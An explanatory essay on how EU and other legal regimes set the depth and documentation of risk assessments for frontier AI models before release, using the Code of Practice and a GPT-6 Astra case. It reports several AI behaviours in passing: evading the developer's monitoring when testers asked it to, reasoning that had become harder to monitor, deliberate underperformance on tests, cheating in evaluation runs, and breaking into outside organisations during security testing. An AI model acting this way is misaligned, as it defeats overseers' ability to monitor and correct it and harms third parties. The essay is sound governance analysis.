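# Legal standards for the depth and documentation of risk assessments before frontier AI models are released

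## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is and who decides how deep it goes

In a pre-deployment risk assessment, a developer examines what harm an AI model could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model. The practice centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers began doing these assessments voluntarily, but laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require parts of them. These laws mostly define how thorough an assessment must be in broad terms such as "appropriate", so someone has to decide what those terms require for a particular model.

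The procedure for assessing risk is much older than AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes it from international standards for risk management and product safety and divides it into five stages. Planning sets the scope of the work and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification finds the sources of harm, analysis estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and evaluation compares that estimate with the criteria. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it meets them. AI developers use "evaluation" differently, to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Such a test is one input to the analysis stage.

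### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes and runs code well. One hazard is that the model could help someone with no training in computer security carry out a cyberattack. Listing this hazard is already a decision about depth, because the company won't test for hazards it hasn't listed. How the company describes the hazard also matters. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies look mainly at what a model can do and less systematically at how people will access it and what they will connect it to. Those details could determine whether an untrained attacker succeeds, because an agent that types the commands itself is a different hazard from a chatbot that gives advice, even when both use the same model.

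"Helps a novice attack something" is too vague for an assessor to estimate, so they write a specific scenario. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector (the route the attack takes). They grade actors on a five-level scale from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable nation-states). In one of their nine scenarios, an OC1 actor uses deceptive emails to attack an organisation with money or valuable data. They dropped combinations they judged unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. That was a sensible way to save effort in 2025, but it assumes limits on what amateurs can do, and a capable model might change those limits.

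The next step is to test the model. Automated benchmarks are the cheaper option. One example is Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Trials with human participants cost more. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one that the research institute RAND ran on commission from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a series of hacking challenges, and a randomly chosen half could use leading AI models. On the easiest chain of attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without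 AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant.

A company that saw that result might well have concluded that its model was of little use to amateurs. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models carry out work on a computer themselves. The models, available to the public as of April 2026, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain prompts with no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so it cannot show how much each contributed. This hardly matters for the risk assessment, since a real attacker would get both.

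The contrast shows why testers care about elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. A test can understate the hazard if it allows the model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its later users will have. Ziosi and colleagues list all of these among the common weaknesses of current tests.

A test result is still not an estimate of risk. To get from one to the other, Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities for each scenario:

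expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They first estimate the result if attackers get no useful help from AI (the baseline), then the result if they do. The difference is the uplift. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists this as one of the few approaches that have so far given the field a method.

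Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each attempt an attack ten times a year. The attack has three independent steps, each with a 20 percent chance of working, and a successful attack costs the victim $25,000. Each attempt then has a 0.8 percent chance of success (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which gives 80 successes and $2 million of damage a year. Now suppose a model raises the chance of each step to 30 percent and doubles the number of people who try. The chance of success more than triples, to 2.7 percent, and the yearly damage rises to $13.5 million. The same calculation can be used to value a safeguard. One that kept the extra thousand people away would halve the damage to $6.75 million.

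The real inputs are much less certain. Murray and colleagues took theirs partly from crime and incident data and partly from expert judgment. They put only one scenario to a panel of nine security specialists, whose estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Most companies skip this kind of estimate and instead set a capability threshold in advance, test whether the model crosses it, and add safeguards if it does. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures risk cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient.

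OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the remaining steps for an actual model, GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI worried that the benchmark's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. It also had experts direct the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

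The company then delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more firmly, added monitoring that can halt suspicious activity, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5 percent is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because other safeguards could still stop an attack that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI used its own judgment to decide that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient.

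The last part of an assessment is the written record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, reports the tests, the results and some unwelcome findings, including that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Later that month it corrected a set of health scores that were wrong because a test had been misconfigured.

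### Depth and documentation

The depth of an assessment depends on how many hazards and scenarios it covers, how demanding its tests are, and how much confidence its conclusion warrants. Documentation is what the developer writes down about the assessment, and for whom. Either can easily be strong while the other is weak. A company could run one benchmark once, on default settings, and publish every prompt, score and line of reasoning. Anyone could check the whole assessment, but it would provide almost no evidence about novices with agents. Another company could spend five months on a trial like RAND's and report only that it found no significant uplift. Outsiders would be unable to tell from that report that its evidence was far better.

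OpenAI published two records of the same work on the same day. Its *Safety overview* (2026) gives the main conclusions about Astra in a page or two, while the system card describes each test. The testing behind both is equally deep.

A long document can also leave out the choices that matter most. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from the same system card. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, the testers could not tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, preferring to overestimate the danger rather than miss it. Martino Lena calls the choice defensible but notes that the card presents it like any other technical detail. In her view, developers make dozens of such choices, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and can meet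 their disclosure duties while revealing little about these choices.

A regulator that doesn't run its own tests has little besides documentation to show how deep an assessment went. A law meant to ensure depth therefore has to require a company to document specific facts that reveal it, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and which scenarios the company considered and dropped.

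### Why depth is contested

More testing takes time and money. Realistic tests need qualified participants or a great deal of computing, and they are becoming more expensive. Sperisen and colleagues think cyber tests now need live defenders who can detect an intruder and fight back, which makes them much more complex and expensive than a set of puzzles. A developer that spends an extra three months on analysis while competitors release their models bears all the losses from the delay, but most of the benefit of preventing an attack goes to other people.

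Slow tests can also be out of date by the time their results appear, whatever their effect on profit. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models have since beaten that trend. Nearly nine months passed between the start of the RAND trial and its publication. At the estimated rate, task length would grow almost fourfold in that time. A quick test that the company repeats every month may sometimes protect the public better than one excellent study of a model that nobody uses any more. A test is not worth running if no plausible result would change the decision to release or the choice of safeguards.

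It is harder to let developers decide when a risk assessment is deep enough because they also pay for it. For Astra, OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, built the safeguards and declared them sufficient. There is no sign of bad faith, and the company put its own model in a category that brought delay and extra cost. But a company that had stopped testing too early could publish the same conclusion.

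### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can set the depth of an assessment with a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the content in advance, for example by requiring ten specific tests or at least a hundred attempts by the model. A standard uses an open word, such as "proportionate" or "sufficient", and leaves the content to be decided later. In traffic law, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization also publish "standards", but these are often full of precise rules, which is nearly the opposite of the legal meaning.)

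*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Rules are usually more expensive to write, because the lawmaker has to work out the right conduct beforehand. Standards are more expensive to use, because every company has to work out what they require of it, and a court or regulator has to do so again afterwards. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often and stays much the same. Frontier models are few, and no two generations of them pose quite the same problem, which favours a standard.

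Rapid change in AI also favours an open standard. If a legislature had required a novice trial with chatbots in late 2025, a developer could have passed it the following spring with a model that solved all of RAND's challenges when run as an agent. A duty to test "appropriately" would have covered the agent without an amendment. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of regulatory approaches to frontier AI that calls open standards "principles", adds that lawmakers may lack the expertise to write good rules. It also says that companies are tempted to comply only superficially or exploit gaps in the rules, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

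Under a standard, a developer cannot be sure beforehand that it has done enough, and a regulator has a hard time proving that it has not. The developer has to interpret the standard, and it has both the most knowledge and the strongest interest in a lenient reading. Kaplow assumes that someone eventually defines what the standard requires by applying it to a case. If no court or regulator does, companies' own interpretation of "proportionate" stands.

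Most regimes combine specific rules with broad principles. The EU's AI Act uses a numerical threshold, 10^25 operations of training compute, to identify the models that face the heaviest duties, but it describes much of what those duties involve in broad terms. The balance can also change over time. *From Principles to Rules* describes how requirements often start vague and become more specific as good practice emerges. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction from the 1990s, towards broader principles, after its detailed requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

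### Four questions to ask of any regime

Four questions bring out the differences between one legal regime and another, in AI as in older fields of safety law.

1. Who sets the depth of the analysis? It may be a legislature, a regulator that issues guidance, a court after an accident, or the company itself.
2. What must the company write down? Some regimes want test results and a conclusion. Others want the reasoning too, and the most demanding version is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
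3. Who checks? Reading a company's report is a much weaker check than rerunning its tests, and neither does much good if the checker has no power to act on what it finds.
4. What happens when the hazard is new? For email fraud there are years of crime figures from which to build a baseline. There is nothing comparable for a model that evades the systems its developer uses to watch it, which OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes do when testers told it to try. The assessor can then assume the worst, keep testing, or release the model under restrictions and watch what happens, and the law may or may not say which.

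## The EU Code of Practice: how deep to assess and what to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put a model on the market, to assess any frontier model with "systemic risk". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists their duties: test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread widely, for example through products other companies build on the model.

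Those duties don't specify how many scenarios a company should study or how thoroughly it should test. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments on how to assess, limit and report systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

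Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

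The legal certainty is also limited. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore decide that a company had followed every measure and still breached Article 55. That would be awkward for the Commission, which has declared the Code adequate. A dispute over whether the company had followed the Code seems more likely, and much of it would depend on how the word "appropriate" is interpreted.

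### How the Code sets depth

The chapter opens with recitals, statements of principle that guide how the rest is read. Under the proportionality principle in recital (c), the degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documentation and reporting, should match the systemic risk at each point in the model's life. A company need not repeat an earlier assessment that still fits the model.

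On its own, that principle would let a company test lightly because it had already decided that the risk was low. Recital (a) makes this harder to justify, because signatories accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Suppose a model can't write a working program. A cheap benchmark would show this, and the company could reasonably stop there when it considers whether amateurs might use the model to break into other companies. Now suppose the model writes good code but does badly on the same benchmark. Perhaps the test gave it poor tools or too few attempts. The result is not conclusive, so the company has to go on to better tests. A cheap test can clear a plainly weak model under this recital, but it will rarely clear a strong one. (The word "often" leaves room for exceptions, which the recital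 does not describe.)

Recital (g) adds the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data are too limited or too poor for a complete assessment. The only consequence it states is that companies should extrapolate from the pace of AI adoption and research when they list risks. A company therefore can't leave a hazard off the list merely because nobody has observed it yet. But the recital doesn't require companies to hold back a model whose hazards are poorly understood. Any such duty has to come from the later rules on acceptable risk.

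In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, two words that also appear in the EU courts' three-part test of proportionality. They define "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Where the Code demands the state of the art, a company in a dispute can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors run the same one. That defence has a better chance where the Code demands only what is appropriate, because the definition allows for best practice, which the industry itself decides.

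### From the first tests to the decision to release

A signatory first writes a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The signatory must specify in the Framework the trigger points at which it will run quick tests during a model's life, and explain why it chose them. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a decision to give more people access. Samwald and colleagues call these tests "lighter-touch" and exempt them from the strict standards that apply before release, so an automated benchmark is enough.

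The company in the earlier example, whose model writes and runs code well, might run its cyber benchmark each time it doubles the computing power used for training. If the score jumps, the company has to decide whether to widen the assessment, deepen it, or start the full procedure early. Whatever the score, it must complete the full procedure before it puts the model on the market. Measure 1.2 divides the full procedure into four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

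Identification leaves the company less freedom than it would have without the Code. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

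To identify other systemic risks, the company compiles its own list from broad categories such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights. An appendix gives it 14 capabilities, ten tendencies and 13 features of a model's setting to consider as possible sources of risk. These include a model's ability to detect testing and a tendency to collude with other models. The company can conclude that there are no further systemic risks, but it must describe to the AI Office how it reached its list.

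A company must next decide how many scenarios to write for each risk. Measure 2.2, which is one sentence long, requires the scenarios to be appropriate, including in number and level of detail. Murray and colleagues used nine for cyber misuse alone. Because the Code gives no number, a company that wrote two could argue that two were appropriate.

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. These must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed set of questions. This is one of the more useful provisions for new hazards, because a benchmark can only measure what its designers thought of. The company again decides how much open-ended testing to do.

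Once a company has test results, Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require it to model how the harm could come about, building on its scenarios, and then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The methods must be state of the art, but the estimate can take almost any form, from a probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate". These two rules are in tension. The AI Office could argue that a one-word score falls short of the state of the art now that Murray and colleagues have shown how to estimate harm in monetary terms. A company could reply that those estimates are not yet fit for decisions.

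Under Measure 4.1, the company then decides whether each risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria set in advance, usually tiers that the company defines itself. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The last condition could soon matter to OpenAI, which placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. If it has no higher level, OpenAI needs to define one.

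The company must also leave a safety margin between the risk it has measured and the highest risk it will accept. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the risk itself (for instance, the model may become more capable after the tests), the assessment (the tests may not have revealed everything the model can do) and the safeguards (users may find ways around them).

Some invented figures show what this could mean. A company has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60 percent of a set of realistic attacks, and its new model completes 50 percent. In the past, users have achieved about 5 percentage points more than the company's tests predicted. The company expects better tools to add another 8 points in the months after release. Adding both to the test result gives 63 percent, so the company has to treat the model as over the 60 percent limit.

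Signatories don't have to do this arithmetic, however. The margin need only be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and a company could state in general terms that it had considered all three kinds of uncertainty. For a poorly understood hazard, precaution would have its main effect through the margin, since greater uncertainty should mean a wider one. Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead until it can show that the risk is acceptable with the margin included.

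### Rigour, elicitation and outside evaluators

Appendix 3 requires tests in the full procedure to have internal validity, meaning the result is accurate within the test, and external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Other people must also be able to reproduce the tests. Samwald and colleagues give examples of how to show each property, such as using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and recording how the test setting differs from the real world.

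The rules on elicitation are more specific. The company must reduce the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including through deliberate underperformance by the model. It must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in its own scenarios and test the model with tools like those that users will have. A chatbot trial like RAND's would therefore not be enough for a company that planned to sell its model as a coding agent.

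How thoroughly a company must test its model therefore depends on the scenarios it writes. If a scenario involves a hobbyist, the testing only has to match a hobbyist's skill, while a scenario involving a hostile state would require far more work. Choosing undemanding scenarios may be the most effective way to reduce the work of an assessment under the Code. The Code only requires the number and detail of scenarios to be appropriate, so the AI Office would benefit from reading the scenarios in a report first.

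The appendix also covers the people and resources behind a test. Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the hazard, which a doctorate or three years' relevant work experience would indicate. They need enough computing power to repeat runs, and suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Four weeks is enough for benchmarks and many agent tests, but RAND's trial with human participants took five months.

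Outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company must also test the model for each systemic risk. The company is exempt if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, or if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must count the lack of an outside check as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

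The Code lets a company choose who evaluates its model, so the company can turn away any particular institute as long as another qualified evaluator does the work. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

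After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This lets outsiders look for what the company missed, although the public is already using the model by then.

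### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company that releases a small, cheap version of a model it has already assessed would learn little from repeating the full assessment. Appendix 2 lets it compare the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full procedure, in which case the AI Office must have received its report. The company must also know the reference model well, as it normally does if it built the model, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

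The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions. First, the company must foresee no materially different scenario for it. Second, it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Third, the company must know of no other change, such as in the tools the model can use, that would materially increase the risk. The comparison must include a margin for measurement error and for gaps in the company's knowledge of the reference model.

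If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need outside evaluators before release and doesn't have to give outsiders special access afterwards. The status applies to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for biological weapons and still have to meet the full requirements for cyberattacks. If the model qualifies for every risk the company identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

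This seems a sensible way to save work, and it can't exempt a model that beats its predecessors on the relevant benchmarks. But each new model may be slightly more capable than its reference, as long as the risk doesn't materially increase, and many such steps could add up to a large one. The text probably prevents this, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full procedure, and a model that used the relief has skipped parts of it. Samwald and colleagues do not say this explicitly, so a company could read the appendix differently. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, which is a long time for a model already on the market.

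### The Model Report

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Its main element, under Measure 7.2, is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead.

The statement of conditions is especially useful to a regulator because the company writes down in advance what would defeat its argument. The company in the cyber example might argue that its model is acceptable because the model refuses most requests for help with an attack and the company can cut off users who get around the refusals. One condition would then be that nobody steals the model and runs it elsewhere. If somebody does, the company can hardly claim that its original argument still stands.

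Measure 7.3 requires the report to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and describe the access and resources its testers had.

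Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the company from picking the most flattering examples. But if a model cheated in 5 percent of its runs, five random samples would include at least one such run only 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^5), compared with 92 percent for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must separately provide any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the company decides which runs those are, so five samples will often be too few for the Office to notice a problem that the company overlooked.

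The report must also include outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality permits, and the company must justify the absence of an outside evaluator. Measure 7.5 requires information about developments that change the wider picture of risk. One of its examples is a model whose chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) has become harder for people to read. OpenAI reported a problem of this kind with Astra in its public system card. A signatory must report such a finding because it affects how well any company could monitor similar models.

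The company must update the report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been seriously weakened, for example by a serious incident with a similar model, new tools that make the model more capable, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

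The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It receives the whole text, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to remove. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the complete test results. The company must still supply an interim version without delay, with its justification and the information on wider changes in risk. The Code has no step at which the Office approves a release.

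Smaller companies may reduce the level of detail in the report as far as their size and capacity require, and they can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. These allowances don't permit them to release a model whose risks are unacceptable.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A system card on a company's website therefore may not reflect what the AI Office has received.

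### What the Code fixes by number

Most of the figures in the Code concern deadlines and paperwork.

| Matter | Fixed by number | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch tests | Nothing | "Appropriate" trigger points, which the company chooses and justifies |
| Scenarios | Nothing | "Appropriate" number and level of detail |
| Time for evaluations | At least 20 business days, as an example | How much longer a new or difficult method needs |
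| Safety margin | Nothing | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" |
| Samples in the Model Report | Five per relevant evaluation | A "sufficiently large number" if the AI Office asks for more |
| Delivery of the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Whether the company is acting in good faith |
| Updates | Every six months for the most capable models | A "reasonable" time to complete other updates |
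| First report of a serious incident | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Level of detail |
| Records of the model and its tests | Ten years | Which decisions count as "key" and belong in the company's records |

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards helps explain why the drafters set a deadline in advance but left the number of scenarios open. The right number of scenarios varies between models, whereas the same deadline works equally well for all of them.

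That leaves the AI Office with the usual difficulty of proving a breach of an open standard. But unlike anyone else, it receives every signatory's unredacted reports, so it can compare them. If one company studied 30 cyber scenarios and another studied three for a similar model, the Office can ask the second company why. Over time, such comparisons could give "appropriate" a more definite meaning.

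### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to a model and test it, and order a company to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it or have the company recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

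According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office's "first tool of choice" is a technical compliance dialogue, in which the Office and a provider discuss how to improve the provider's practices. These dialogues began in the first year and continue alongside the new powers. They suit a vague standard because a company can find out what the Office regards as enough before making an expensive mistake. But the dialogues are private, so other companies can't learn the standard from them as they could from a court judgment.

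The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which appeared the following weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

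More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright and training data. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they handle outside safety recommendations. Some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The questions about evaluators are directly relevant to the depth of assessment because a company can formally satisfy the Code while giving an evaluator too little access to find anything.

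The requests followed several incidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a platform for programmers (Hugging Face, according to Soares) during security testing, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents expose a weakness in a procedure that concentrates on release. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but for much of the time before that it need only run lighter-touch tests at moments it chooses. A demanding cyber test can itself cause harm if the model gets out of the test environment, so deeper testing calls for better containment. The Code's security appendix does require companies to isolate models under development.

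A request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. The Commission was still reviewing the replies when that report appeared on 11 October. Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before it sends a request, and each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

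The Office is also gaining ways to check what companies tell it. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel. They could be the best source on whether a company cut an assessment short, because few outsiders would know. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself.

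Official guidance has begun to clarify some of the vague terms. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose and by general principles such as proportionality, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on scenarios or safety margins would do more to clarify how deep assessments should go. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen has said that the Commission is advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes.

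### Objections from both sides

When Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, so it apparently did not object to the depth of risk assessment. It described other parts of the Code and the Act as harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach.

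Kaplan's second point has some merit. Article 55 requires companies to test their models but imposes no general duty to use outside evaluators for each systemic risk. The drafters can reply that nobody has to sign. Their statement, hosted on the Future of Life Institute's website, describes the chapter as one way to comply with part of the Act's obligations. A company may still worry that the AI Office will measure every alternative against the Code, which would make the Code less voluntary than it looks.

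The complaint about uncertainty is weaker because the Code, though vague in places, is less vague than Article 55. A company that relies on Article 55 alone has no agreed list of measures to use when persuading the AI Office that it complies.

Other critics think the Code leaves companies too much freedom. Martino Lena extends her complaint about hidden choices, such as when to stop testing, to the Code. She accepts that signatories must justify some choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but points out that they also decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) and said it would accept no further loss in its ability to monitor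 that reasoning. She argues that more experts or better tests would not settle whether this was good enough, because the answer depends on what people mean by "safe".

The Code partly addresses this in Measure 10.1, which requires companies to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. Ending testing after four weeks, with some scenarios still unexplored, looks like a key decision. But the company need not put these records together until the Office asks for them, and the Office has to know what to ask for.

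Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the steps at which a company has to make a judgment that science alone can't settle. The list could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each company would record its decision at each step and the principle behind it, and the AI Office could compare companies and question the outliers. She doesn't want the regulator to dictate the decisions, because she thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed safety standards.

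Listing when and why a company stopped testing would take little effort compared with more testing, and it would make shallow assessments easier to spot. But companies might fill in the list with stock phrases, and even an honest entry wouldn't show whether testing had stopped too early. To find that out, someone would have to keep testing the model, which the AI Office now has the legal power to do.

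## The EU proportionality test applied to model evaluations

The AI Office can press a company for more thorough tests, but the EU principle of proportionality limits how much it may demand. The principle forbids public authorities to do more than they need to achieve their objectives (Lenaerts, 2021, *Proportionality as a matrix principle promoting the effectiveness of EU law*). The classic wording comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990). A measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, the authority must choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

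In this form the principle protects companies by limiting how much testing a regulator can demand. It doesn't define how much testing is enough, which is the aim of recital (c) of the Code. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, is the fullest attempt to apply the principle to AI.

Half of the 22 authors work for the European Commission, nine at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre. The others come from universities and organisations that study or test AI models, such as RAND. All 22 write in a personal capacity, and the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) adds that the article does not commit the AI Office. The article is still one of the best public clues to how the Office's staff understand the word "appropriate".

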